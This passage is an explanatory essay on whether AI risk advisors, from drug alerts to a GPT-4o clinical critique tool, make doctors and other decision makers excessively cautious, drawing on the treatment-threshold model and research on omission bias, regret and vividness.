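# Do AI Risk Advisors Make Human Decision Makers Too Cautious?

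## What excessive caution is and why risk advisors might cause it

A risk advisor is software that tells a human decision maker what could go wrong with a decision and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals build it into the screens doctors use to order drugs. Judges see its output when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and loan officers see it when they review an application. Some clinics now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read and comment on clinicians' notes. One worry is that doctors, judges and lenders who keep reading about possible harm will become too cautious and turn down actions that are worth the risk.

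A doctor might order warfarin for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood clots form in the heart. A clot can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Warfarin, an anticoagulant, makes strokes less likely by slowing clotting, but it can also cause serious bleeding, sometimes inside the skull. Before the order goes through, a message about bleeding appears on the screen, and the doctor can go ahead, change the order or drop it.

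Doctors were hesitant to prescribe warfarin long before any AI system commented on it. *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, a survey of Canadian physicians, found that perceived bleeding risk and the risk of falls were common reasons for reluctance to prescribe it. Respondents reported prescribing it to 70 to 75% of patients with atrial fibrillation, while earlier estimates of actual use ranged from 19% to 78%.

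### Kinds of risk advisor

The message on the doctor's screen could take several forms. A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, without advice on what to do. For the warfarin patient it might read "major bleeding within a year: 4%", and the doctor would have to find any other information needed for the decision, including the chance of a stroke without the drug. An alert is a message triggered by a rule, for instance because the patient already takes aspirin. Some alerts appear in a corner of the screen without interrupting the doctor. An interruptive alert makes the doctor acknowledge it before continuing work, and a hard stop blocks the order unless the doctor takes special steps, such as phoning a pharmacist. A recommendation names a choice, such as "do not prescribe".

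The newest kind is a written critique, in which a language model reads the record and comments on the plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It runs whenever a clinician finishes a key field of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may leave unopened, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. A red response therefore combines an interruptive alert, a recommendation and an argument for the recommendation, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them influenced the clinician.

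A doctor who can see the reasons for a warning can reject them, and US regulation depends partly on whether doctors can review those reasons. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on which programs fall outside its rules for medical devices. A law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports the agency's view that software for time-critical decisions might not let a clinician independently review the basis of its advice. The FDA left open which decisions count as time-critical.

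### The worry as five premises

"Warnings make people too cautious" is a chain of claims. For the doctor with the warfarin order it runs as follows:

1. The advice dwells on the harms of acting. The message is about bleeding, and no message about stroke appears when a doctor prescribes nothing.
2. The doctor attends to the message instead of clicking it away.
3. Attention to the harm moves the doctor away from prescribing.
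4. Fear of blame adds to the push, because the record now shows that the doctor saw a warning.
5. The resulting shift is larger than the risks justify.

The argument needs every link except fear of blame, which only strengthens it. For example, if doctors ignore the messages, the messages cannot make them too cautious.

How engineers build an advisor largely determines whether its advice focuses on the harms of acting. Software that checks only orders gives no advice when a clinician doesn't write one. AI Consult also reviews the history, the investigations and the diagnosis, and Penda wrote its instructions so that missing vital signs trigger a red response. An advisor designed this way will often push a clinician towards doing more. Design also affects whether clinicians pay attention to the advice. In live testing, Penda's staff found that when they set the threshold for flagging a problem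 too low, the program raised alerts too often and clinicians could begin to ignore it.

The claim that attention to a harm discourages people from acting draws on omission bias, a preference for harm caused by not acting over equal or lesser harm caused by acting. Doctors prescribing warfarin have shown this pattern, though they were reacting to their own patients and not to software. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied 530 physicians in Ontario who each had a patient suffer a major bleed while taking the drug. It compared other patients with atrial fibrillation whom the same physicians treated in the 90 days before and after the bleed. The odds of getting warfarin were 21% lower afterwards (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). When a patient who was not on warfarin had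 a stroke, the physician's later warfarin prescribing did not change significantly. Neither event changed how often the physicians prescribed ACE inhibitors, heart and blood-pressure drugs used as a control, so they had not become reluctant to prescribe in general.

That asymmetry is what one would expect if the worry about risk advisors is right. The statistical evidence for it is thin, since one end of the interval is at no effect. A haemorrhage in a doctor's own patient is also a much stronger stimulus than a pop-up. The study does not show whether the patients who went without warfarin should have had it. Judging that requires a standard for how likely a patient must be to benefit before the drug is worth giving.

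### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of benefit above which acting is better than not acting. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it for medicine in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. A patient either needs the treatment or does not, and the doctor either gives it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. Let U1 be the utility of treating a patient who needs it and U2 that of treating one who does not. Let U3 be the utility of leaving untreated a patient who needs treatment and U4 that of leaving untreated one who does not. If p is the probability that this patient needs treatment, then:

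```
expected utility of treating      = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
expected utility of not treating  = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4
```

Pauker and Kassirer call U1 − U3 the benefit, B, which is what a patient who needs treatment gains from getting it. The harm, H, is U4 − U2, which is what a patient who does not need treatment loses by getting it. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when that quantity is positive, which happens when

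```
p > H / (B + H)
```

In the warfarin case, a patient who "needs" the drug is one who would have a stroke without it. Suppose B is 10 units and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor then sees the message about bleeding. It gives the doctor no new information, but it draws attention to bleeding, so H feels like 3 and the doctor's working threshold rises to 3/13, or about 23%. The doctor therefore withholds the drug from a patient whose probability of needing it is 15%, even though treatment would have been worth 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65 units.

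| Probability that the patient needs treatment | Value of treating if H is 1 | Value of treating if H feels like 3 | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | −2.35 | none: no drug either way |
| 15% | +0.65 | −1.05 | drug withheld, 0.65 units lost |
| 20% | +1.20 | −0.40 | drug withheld, 1.20 units lost |
| 60% | +5.60 | +4.80 | none: drug given either way |

The harm is limited to patients at intermediate risk. It is close to zero for a patient just above 9%, rises to about 1.5 units just below 23%, and then disappears, because above 23% the patient gets the drug anyway. A study whose patients all had very high or very low risks could miss the effect entirely.

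In the example, the amount of risk the doctor would tolerate changed while the doctor's estimate of p stayed the same. This is a threshold shift. A warning can also change the doctor's estimate of the risk, and experimenters studying court and lending decisions have measured the two effects separately.

The formula is easy to misuse with drugs that prevent clots. Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of a trial of rivaroxaban, a newer anticoagulant, in patients who had already had one clot. Another clot occurred in 7.1% of the patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%, and they put the added harm from bleeding at 4.8%. An analyst who counts the rate of new clots twice, as part of the benefit and again as the probability of disease, gets a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends and no doctor follows. Counting it once means dividing the harm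 by the relative reduction (0.048/0.812), so the drug is worth giving when the chance of another clot exceeds 5.9%. If refusals to prescribe were judged against the 83% threshold, almost none would look too cautious.

### Evidence that felt harm can outrun calculated harm

The worked example assumes that H can "feel like" more than it is. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) provide some evidence for this in *How do physicians decide to treat*. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and held its probability at 50% throughout. In the base case, 40 of the 41 would treat. When the researchers rewrote the case so that treatment offered less benefit relative to its harm, only 16 would.

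Some shift away from treating was reasonable, because the treatment had become less favorable. But treating was still the better choice in the rewritten case, by the threshold the researchers calculated from published data, and the participants had already read the rule. The other 25 were more cautious than the formula.

The researchers also asked each participant how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who had the disease, and how much they would regret treating one who did not, then derived a personal threshold from the answers. In the rewritten case, these personal thresholds agreed with 31 of the 41 decisions, while the calculated threshold agreed with 16. The median participant in that case felt benefit and harm to be about equal, which corresponds to a threshold of about 50%. In the base case, the median ratio of benefit to harm was 3.18 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold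 of about 24%. However, participants supplied both the regrets and the choices, so the regrets may partly be excuses. Across all six cases in the survey, which included a leukaemia scenario, the personal thresholds also predicted decisions only marginally better than the calculated ones.

Those participants had received new information about the treatment. A harder test is whether people become more cautious when a display only repeats what they could already see. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) ran something close to this in *The Risk of Caution*. They had 191 business and finance students play the head of a company's research division and choose which projects to fund. Each project came with seven reviewers' scores and their average. The students competed for cash, with $25 for the top quarter, $100 for the top tenth and no penalty for finishing low. This made a project that divided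 the reviewers the better bet, because it had more chance of a very high result. But when two projects had the same average, the students picked the one with less disagreement 75% of the time.

The experimenters then repeated the exercise but added a line showing the variance, a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed, which anyone could have worked out from the scores. In the first round, students had been 5 percentage points less likely to choose a high-variance project than a low-variance one with the same average. When the variance was shown, the gap grew to 9 points, and students now tended to prefer a middling project over a better one if reviewers disagreed more about the better one.

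So a display that adds no information can make people more cautious, to their own detriment. However, every student saw the version without the variance first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the change. The students also had no option of waiting, so despite its title the experiment doesn't measure what people lose by delaying. And funding a safe project is as much an action as funding a risky one, so the result concerns aversion to uncertainty more than reluctance to act.

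### When less action is the right response

Caution is excessive when the harm it prevents is expected to be smaller than the other harms it causes and the benefits it gives up. A fall in prescribing after a warning does not show that clinicians are too cautious, because the warning may be correct. Korom and colleagues describe a case in which a red response from AI Consult helped a clinician find and remove an unnecessary antibiotic, which left the patient better off.

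The two situations can look alike, as the case of the warfarin patient at 15% shows. Suppose the message reveals that the patient takes another drug that makes bleeding far more dangerous, so that H really is 3. Withholding warfarin now spares the patient an expected loss of 1.05 units. An observer who counts prescriptions sees a warning followed by a cancelled order in both versions. A warning can also correct the doctor's estimate of p, for instance by showing that the heart tracing belongs to someone else.

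The doctor's starting point matters as well. A mildly alarming warning would improve the decisions of a doctor who had been prescribing at 5%, below the 9% threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues judge that over-treatment dominates American medicine. If they are right, warnings prevent some treatment that patients are better off without.

The threshold also depends on whose H is used, because patients differ enormously in how they weigh a bleed against a clot. In the studies that *The threshold model revisited* draws on, most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the rivaroxaban threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which puts their threshold at 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding at all, and if they decline the drug, they are following their own values and not being excessively cautious. The same can't be said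 of a doctor who inflates H out of fear of a lawsuit, because the doctor gets the protection while the patient carries the risk of stroke.

The outcome of a single case is very weak evidence of whether a decision was too cautious. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out that good decisions may have bad results, and vice versa. A stroke in an untreated patient, for example, does not show that withholding treatment was wrong. Evidence of excessive caution has to come from many decisions, with a defensible estimate of p, B and H for each.

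### Withholding, delaying and adding

A doctor who fears a bad outcome can withhold warfarin, put the decision off until the next appointment, or add something, such as a brain scan, extra blood tests, or a night in hospital for observation. In a courtroom, the cautious choice is often the more active one, because a judge who fears a new crime orders detention or an electronic tag. Research that measures only whether people went ahead will miss the delays and additions.

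When additional testing is an option, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replace the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing threshold", treat at once above the "test-treatment threshold", and test between them, letting the result decide.

An inflated H raises the probability up to which testing seems better than immediate treatment. Suppose a test could reveal with certainty whether the patient needs warfarin, and its risk, expense and delay total 0.5 units. (No such test exists for future strokes, but assuming a perfect one simplifies the arithmetic.) Testing is better than withholding the drug when p × 10 exceeds 0.5, which means p is above 5%. It is better than immediate treatment when (1 − p) × H exceeds 0.5. If H is 1, that holds up to a probability of 50%. If H feels like 3, it holds up to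 83%. Patients between 50% and 83%, who should have had the drug straight away, now get a test first, and the doctor looks thorough for ordering it. Each loses at most a third of a unit, but they occupy a much wider band of probabilities than the patients who go untreated in the earlier example.

If the same test is available, the patient at 15% should have it, because testing is worth 1.0 unit and treating immediately is worth 0.65. So added tests don't prove excessive caution, and neither do cancelled prescriptions. According to a National Academies text, a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. In the text's example, the probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. With a threshold of 9%, or even 23%, the doctor would treat either way, so the test wouldn't affect the decision.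 Penda applied a similar standard when it audited an early version of AI Consult. Its reviewers classed encouragement to run unnecessary tests as "actively harmful" advice, along with wrong diagnoses, and found no harmful responses in a sample of 100 cases.

### Irreversible harm and waiting for information

Giving irreversible harm extra weight, beyond its probability and severity, does not settle whether to prescribe warfarin, because both a bleed into the brain and a stroke can kill. The threshold model already accounts for part of this concern, because death and permanent disability make H large, which raises the threshold. Gouvernet and colleagues list among the model's assumptions that both the benefit lost by not treating and the harm suffered from treating are finite, so no harm can outweigh everything else. If H were infinite, no probability short of certainty would justify the drug.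 But a doctor who gave infinite weight to irreversible harm would have the same reason never to withhold it, because an untreated patient could die of a stroke.

The case for waiting is stronger when one option can't be reversed and the other can. Once a surgeon has removed an organ, later information can't change that decision, whereas a patient who waits can still have the operation. Warfarin is different because a doctor can start or stop it next week with equal ease, but nobody can reverse a bleed or stroke that happens in the meantime.

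Waiting for information is therefore sometimes the best choice. For the patient at 15%, treating at once is worth 0.65 units. Knowing for certain whether the patient needs the drug would be worth 1.5 units, because the doctor would then prescribe it only if needed. A delay should therefore do at most 0.85 units of harm, counting added stroke risk and everything else. Real information is less than certain, so the true limit is lower. To the doctor for whom H feels like 3, treating at once looks worse than doing nothing, so certainty seems to be worth the full 1.5 units. That doctor will accept a delay that does 1.2 units of harm and consider it prudent, although it leaves the patient 0.35 units worse off than treating the same day.

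## Omission bias and the dispute about it

Omission bias may be one reason the harm of prescribing a drug feels larger to a doctor than it is. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004) counts a preference for inaction as omission bias only when inaction does at least as much harm as acting would. By this definition, a doctor shows omission bias if they withhold warfarin to avoid causing a bleed when the patient's risk of stroke is larger, but not if the bleed really is the greater danger.

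In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) sort experiments on the bias by what people have to compare. In some, people judge two characters who reach the same bad outcome, one by acting and the other by doing nothing. In others, people face a single choice in which acting does some harm and doing nothing does more. In still others, each option is better in one way and worse in another, and the experimenter records whether people stay with the one that takes no action. The choice between a harmful act and a more harmful omission is closest to the warfarin decision.

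### Other reasons for holding back

A doctor can also avoid acting out of attachment to the status quo, a preference for what is normal, or fear of regret. Small changes to the warfarin case distinguish these motives from omission bias.

If the patient already takes warfarin and the prescription lapses unless the doctor renews it, status quo bias favors renewing it, while omission bias favors letting it lapse. Ritov and Baron (1992) tested choices with this structure in *Status-quo and omission bias*. When keeping things as they were required action, their subjects preferred to let them change. When both options required action, the subjects showed no attachment to the status quo. For a while, then, status quo bias seemed to be just omission bias. But Schweitzer later found some attachment to the status quo even when doing nothing was not an option, as did Baron and Ritov in their 1994 experiments,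 so both biases probably exist.

*A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Prentice and Koehler, 2003) describes a tendency to react more strongly to bad outcomes that arise from abnormal circumstances than to those that arise from normal ones. This normality bias often reinforces omission bias, because doing nothing usually preserves the normal state. But if the doctor works on a ward where every patient with atrial fibrillation gets warfarin, withholding it is abnormal, so normality bias favors giving the drug while omission bias favors withholding it.

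Regret is harder to separate from omission bias. In a well-known pair of stories by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Paul considers switching his shares to another company but doesn't, while George switches his. Each ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had done the opposite. People predict that George will feel worse. A doctor who expects to regret acting, like George, may avoid it even with no view on whether acts are worse than omissions. After seeing an untreated patient have a stroke, the same doctor might expect to regret withholding the drug more than giving it, and would then prescribe it.

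Baron and Ritov gave 62 students in Israel a version of the share story that also varied whether the person got the better or the worse of the two possible results. When the result was the worse one, 68% thought the person who had done nothing would feel better about it, compared with only 39% when it was the better one. Acting seems to magnify whatever feeling the outcome produces. A message about bleeding prompts the doctor to picture the bad outcome, the case in which having acted feels worst.

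### The vaccination experiments

Much of the dispute goes back to *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), which asked people to imagine having a one-year-old child during a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine gave complete protection against the flu but could have fatal side effects. Subjects ticked each death rate for vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any death rate up to 9 in 10,000.

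In an experiment with 20 subjects, the average limit was about 5.5. Someone who stops at 5 is treating a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. If a doctor doubled the weight of bleeding in the same way, counting H as 2 instead of 1, the action threshold for warfarin would rise from 9% to about 17%. The subjects gave much the same answers when asked whether they would support a law requiring vaccination.

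Ritov and Baron then varied the details of the scenario while keeping the odds the same. In one version, 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine, and no test could show which ones. In another, the susceptible children were those with a high level of a certain chemical in the body, again with no test available. In other versions, the risk group was susceptible to death from the flu instead, or vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them.

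| Version of the story | Average limit per 10,000, own child | Average limit per 10,000, law for all children |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| Some children are susceptible to death from flu | 5.46 | 6.25 |
| Some children are susceptible to death from the vaccine | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| The same, with a chemical as the explanation | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Deaths come from vaccine failure, not side effects | 7.13 | 6.83 |

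Mentioning a group at risk from the vaccine made 12 of the 20 subjects less willing to vaccinate and made 2 of them more willing. Mentioning a group at risk from the flu made no significant difference. The chemical explanation lowered the limit further for 10 subjects and raised it for none, although it contained no useful information about their own child.

Ritov and Baron attribute this to missing information. It normally makes sense to find out whether a child is in a risk group before acting, and that rule seems to influence people even when nobody can find out. Ritov and Baron also checked two other explanations. One was that subjects might have suspected a determined parent could get the test done somewhere, so they told 22 more people that the test existed but only worked at birth, and that it had not been available when their child was born. Eight of them still became less willing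 to vaccinate, and one became more willing.

Subjects might also have assumed the worst, that their own child was in the risk group. Another experiment tested this by asking 40 people how deadly the flu would have to be before they vaccinated. In two versions, the vaccine killed 100 children in 100,000, all from a risk group. The group numbered 1,000 in the first version, so a child in it had a 10% chance of dying, and 10,000 in the second, which made the chance 1%. A parent who assumed the worst should have demanded a far deadlier flu in the first version. The average answers were 7,739 flu deaths per 100,000 in the first and 7,287 in the second, and the effect of the risk group did not differ significantly between the versions.

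A drug alert can easily have this form. "Some patients bleed more readily on warfarin" is true, but if nobody can tell whether this patient is one of them, it gives the doctor no reason to change an estimate that already averages over all patients. The students who avoided projects after Carson and colleagues showed them the variance were reacting to a similarly uninformative detail. However, the vaccine experiments used small samples and hypothetical parents and children.

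### From tennis players to parents

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) looked at decisions other than vaccination. In its best-known story, a club tennis player named John is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl, who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl picks that dressing unprompted, and John, who had been about to recommend it, says nothing. Ten of 33 subjects thought the recommendation was worse than the silence, none thought the silence was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference.

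In another of their scenarios, a disease carried a 20% risk of serious harm, and a treatment would remove that risk but carried a 15% risk of its own. In 13% of cases, subjects chose no treatment and explained that they did not want to be responsible for causing the harm. When the numbers were reversed, making the treatment riskier, they preferred it in only 2% of cases. It made no difference whether they answered as the patient, a physician or a public-health official. Spranca and colleagues also found that people who rated harmful omissions more leniently tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

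The best evidence from real choices in this early work is a survey by Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They wrote to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or would not. Those 43 were more likely than the other respondents to think the vaccine more dangerous than going without. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers controlled for each parent's beliefs about the danger (p = 0.004).

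In this group, then, a preference for omission was associated with refusal even after accounting for beliefs about risk, much as a threshold can shift without a change in the estimated risk. But readers of such a magazine are not typical parents, and only about half of them answered. Parents who had already refused the vaccine also had a reason to give answers consistent with that refusal.

### Connolly and Reb's challenge

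In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that this research had not shown any general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. They gave questionnaires to 103 students and 192 other adults. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. The regret people expected to feel explained their intentions better than any general preference for action or inaction, and it led some to favor the vaccine and others to oppose it. In two follow-up studies, few people mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choice.

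Connolly and Reb also argued that the earlier measures made it look as if most people opposed vaccination. The 1990 data give this some support. The scale stopped at 10 deaths in 10,000, so subjects who would have accepted a vaccine slightly more dangerous than the flu couldn't say so, and any careless answer could only count as reluctance. Another experiment asked how deadly the flu would have to be before subjects would accept a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000. The mean answer was 2,584 flu deaths, which would make one vaccine death as bad as 258 flu deaths. The scale that stopped at 10 gave a ratio of about two. A few very large answers can raise a mean that much, but an attitude that varies a hundredfold with the wording of the question should not be used as a number in a formula.

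More recent work on medical judgments also finds that the response format matters. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people relied mostly on how well the treatments worked when they did a matching task, in which they supplied a number to make two options equal. They paid more attention to the patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them.

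However, the objection is weaker against comparisons between versions of the same question, because the scale affects the level of the answers to both versions in the same way. Ritov and Baron ran the risk-group test with 30 subjects on both kinds of scale and got nearly identical effects. Averaged over the two scales, 18 people became less willing to vaccinate when they heard about a group at risk from the vaccine, and 3 became more willing. This result is more useful for risk advisors, because what matters is whether a message changes a decision, not how reluctant the person was before hearing it.

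Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data, collected by methods they considered free of the earlier problems, and again found omission bias. They also found a small preference for what is normal, too small to explain the rest. But they conceded that some of their subjects showed action bias, the opposite tendency, and that omission bias seemed to depend mainly on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act. Responses to the vaccine-failure version had already suggested this. Giving the vaccine is an act either way, yet people accepted more deaths when flu caused them than when the vaccine did. On this account, a doctor would be much less reluctant to stop a patient's warfarin than to start it, even though stopping a drug is an act, because any stroke that followed would seem to come from the disease.

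The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Connolly and Reb deny that most people prefer inaction. Baron and Ritov say that concern is justified if a substantial minority do, and they had written in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias. (Their 1994 summary of one of the vaccine experiments says that most subjects stopped well below 9 deaths in 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with that.) Even a minority would matter to a hospital. If 13% of doctors (the share of no-treatment choices in the 20%-against-15% scenario) withheld warfarin from patients with a 15% probability of needing it, each patient who went without it would lose 0.65 units. That is about 8.5 units for every 100 patients with that probability, treated or not, and a survey of what most doctors do would miss the loss.

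There is a separate disagreement about whether avoiding regret is a bias. A parent who would be haunted by choosing a vaccine that killed their child has some reason to decline it. Ritov and Baron answer that this is a kind of selfishness, because the parent is spared regret at the expense of the child, who bears the risk of death. That seems right for doctors, at least when the patient has not asked for the same trade between risk and regret.

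### Judging others and choosing for oneself

By 2020 psychologists had failed to reproduce many classic findings. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reran the tennis story and one other, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police to protect a neighbor or keeps quiet. They published their plan in advance and recruited 313 Americans online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, whereas the original subjects had read all the endings side by side. Critics suspected that this comparison produced the effect.

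The bias persisted in both stories. Participants judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, with effect sizes (d) of 0.45 and 0.47, meaning the average ratings were a little under half a standard deviation apart. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the action ending would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the silence ending about 62% of the time. The effects on how much compensation participants would award were similar, at 0.40 and 0.53.

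Participants thought that the characters would regret keeping quiet slightly more than acting, the reverse of the pattern in the stories about shares. This is only weak evidence against the idea that doctors avoid acting because they fear regret. John and the witness wanted the harm to happen, and Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined them regretting that they hadn't done more to bring it about.

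The preregistered meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 49 effects from 13 articles. The overall effect was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), so the true average could be anywhere from slight to large. Some signs suggested that journals had favored positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

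That difference weakens the case against risk advisors, because a doctor who reads an alert is making a decision, not judging someone else's. *The omission strategy* argues that researchers should never have used one name for a bias in people's own choices and a bias in their judgments of others. Expected regret is a plausible reason for a person to avoid acting, but someone who condemns a stranger's act has no regret to avoid. Harsher judgments of acts could still affect the doctor indirectly. A doctor with no omission bias may expect a patient's family to have it, and the issue is then blame and liability rather than the doctor's own bias.

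Doctors also sometimes judge each other differently from how the tennis experiments would suggest. *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made* reports interviews with British clinicians about treating heart attacks in patients with advanced kidney disease. Treating the heart can destroy these patients' remaining kidney function. When the clinicians discussed their own decisions, they focused on the risks of treatment, and many described harm from treatment as their fault. They complained more often about delay when discussing other people's decisions. One trainee kidney specialist said of colleagues, "it's often a delay and a reluctance to act".

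### What doctors do

The main experiment on doctors has the same structure as the work on lay people. Aberegg and Terry (2004), in *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*, mailed three written cases to 500 lung specialists. Each case had two versions, and each doctor received one at random. The full results, from 125 replies, appeared in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005).

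The first case concerned a patient with a low probability of pulmonary embolism. The doctors could discharge the patient or continue testing, which was the worse choice. When tests were already under way and stopping them required an action, 71% continued. When nobody had ordered the tests yet, 53% chose to test. In the second case, the doctors had to decide whether to insert a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, in a patient in shock. Going without the catheter was the worse choice. Half the doctors chose it when a drug to raise blood pressure was already running and they could leave the treatment unchanged, compared with 29% when they could not.

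In the third case, a hypothetical trial had suggested that tube feeding, a routine treatment, was harmful. Both versions offered a choice between acting and not acting, and only the status quo differed. The share who used tube feeding hardly changed (54% and 50%). Aberegg and Terry concluded that the status quo has no effect when the choice between acting and not acting is held constant. But with about 60 doctors each, the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Only a quarter of the specialists replied, and the result for pulmonary embolism was only just significant (p = 0.048).

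In the embolism case, the doctors who did nothing ended up providing more medical care, because the default was to continue testing. So omission bias does not reliably lead to less treatment. In a hospital whose software renews warfarin automatically, for example, it would keep patients on the drug.

Doctors do not always stay with the default, either. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomized trial with written scenarios about opioids and surgery, tested whether a longer list of options makes doctors stay with the existing plan. Instead, doctors who saw two or more suitable alternatives had substantially higher odds of switching to one. Random choice could explain some of this, since a doctor who picks at random from a longer list is more likely to pick something new, but the researchers excluded people who rushed or failed attention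 checks. A risk advisor that lists alternatives might therefore move doctors off a plan more effectively than one that only objects to it.

Outside experiments, most reports of omission bias in doctors are anecdotes. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care, found three articles on it. One was a case report in which clinicians treating a 15-year-old boy recognized afterwards that they had given more weight to the risk of bleeding from an anticoagulant than to the risk of a clot growing and reaching the lungs. This is nearly the same as the warfarin case, but it involves only one patient and was judged in hindsight.

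### Action bias in medicine

Medicine also has a strong tradition of intervening. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, found commission bias (another name for action bias) in three studies and linked it to direct harm to patients.

Surveys of surgeons in the same review show why risk aversion does not predict inaction. In a survey of 1,769 general surgeons, risk-averse surgeons were less likely to recommend an operation for the same condition. Among bowel surgeons, risk aversion was associated with adding a procedure. After removing part of the bowel, a surgeon can create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste while the join heals. In one of the surveys, surgeons over 50 were less risk-averse and less likely to create a stoma.

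Prescribing antibiotics is similar. *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration* cites European research in which doctors' avoidance of risk was associated with higher antibiotic use. An untreated infection is a more vivid and immediate danger than resistant bacteria. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* gives the example of a trainee who treats a urinary infection as though it had reached the kidneys, to avoid missing something serious, and pays less attention to the harm the stronger treatment can do.

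Responsibility may push people toward action. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work they did with Hodes in which people in a position of responsibility favored action, and the 2022 meta-analysis found tentative signs that responsibility changes omission bias. But in the 20%-against-15% scenario, subjects who imagined themselves as physicians were no more willing to treat than those who imagined themselves as patients. Researchers have not settled how a professional role affects the bias.

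### After a warning

The disagreement between the experiments matters most for a doctor who has just read a warning. If expected regret drives the doctor's choice, the warning's effect should depend on which harm it describes. In the base case of the embolism survey by Djulbegovic and colleagues, the median participant's regrets implied a treatment threshold of about 24%. A message about bleeding that doubled the regret attached to treating would raise the threshold to 39%. A message about strokes that doubled the regret attached to not treating would lower it to 14%. An advisor such as AI Consult, which also flags what a clinician has left out, could then push towards either caution or treatment.

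If omission bias drives the effect, the message about bleeding should move the doctor further than the other one. The risk-group experiments point that way, since detail about the vaccine's victims changed people's answers and detail about the flu's victims did not. Similarly, the Ontario physicians prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled on it but did not significantly change their prescribing after an untreated patient had a stroke. Neither comparison involved a message on a screen, and the physicians' reaction to the bleed was only marginally significant. A direct test would give doctors equally strong messages about the harm of treating and the harm of not treating, hold the true risks fixed, and compare how far each message moves their decisions.

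## Whether vivid warnings change choices

Two messages about bleeding can contain the same facts but differ in strength because one is more vivid. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) uses a definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in which vivid information holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the reader in space or time. In a mock-jury experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), a man on trial for drunk driving had knocked a bowl off a table at a party. The vivid version added that the bowl held guacamole, which splattered across a white shag carpet, though these details have no bearing on whether the man was drunk.

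To test vividness, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the message constant. Suppose the screen normally shows "major bleeding within a year: 4%" near the bottom of a list of possible harms. A programmer could change that in several ways:

| Change to the message | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Adds "such as a man of 70 whose wife found him unconscious on the kitchen floor" | vividness |
| Adds "this patient also takes aspirin" | information about the patient |
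| Replaces 4% with 8% | the stated probability |
| Moves bleeding to the top of the list | the order of the harms |

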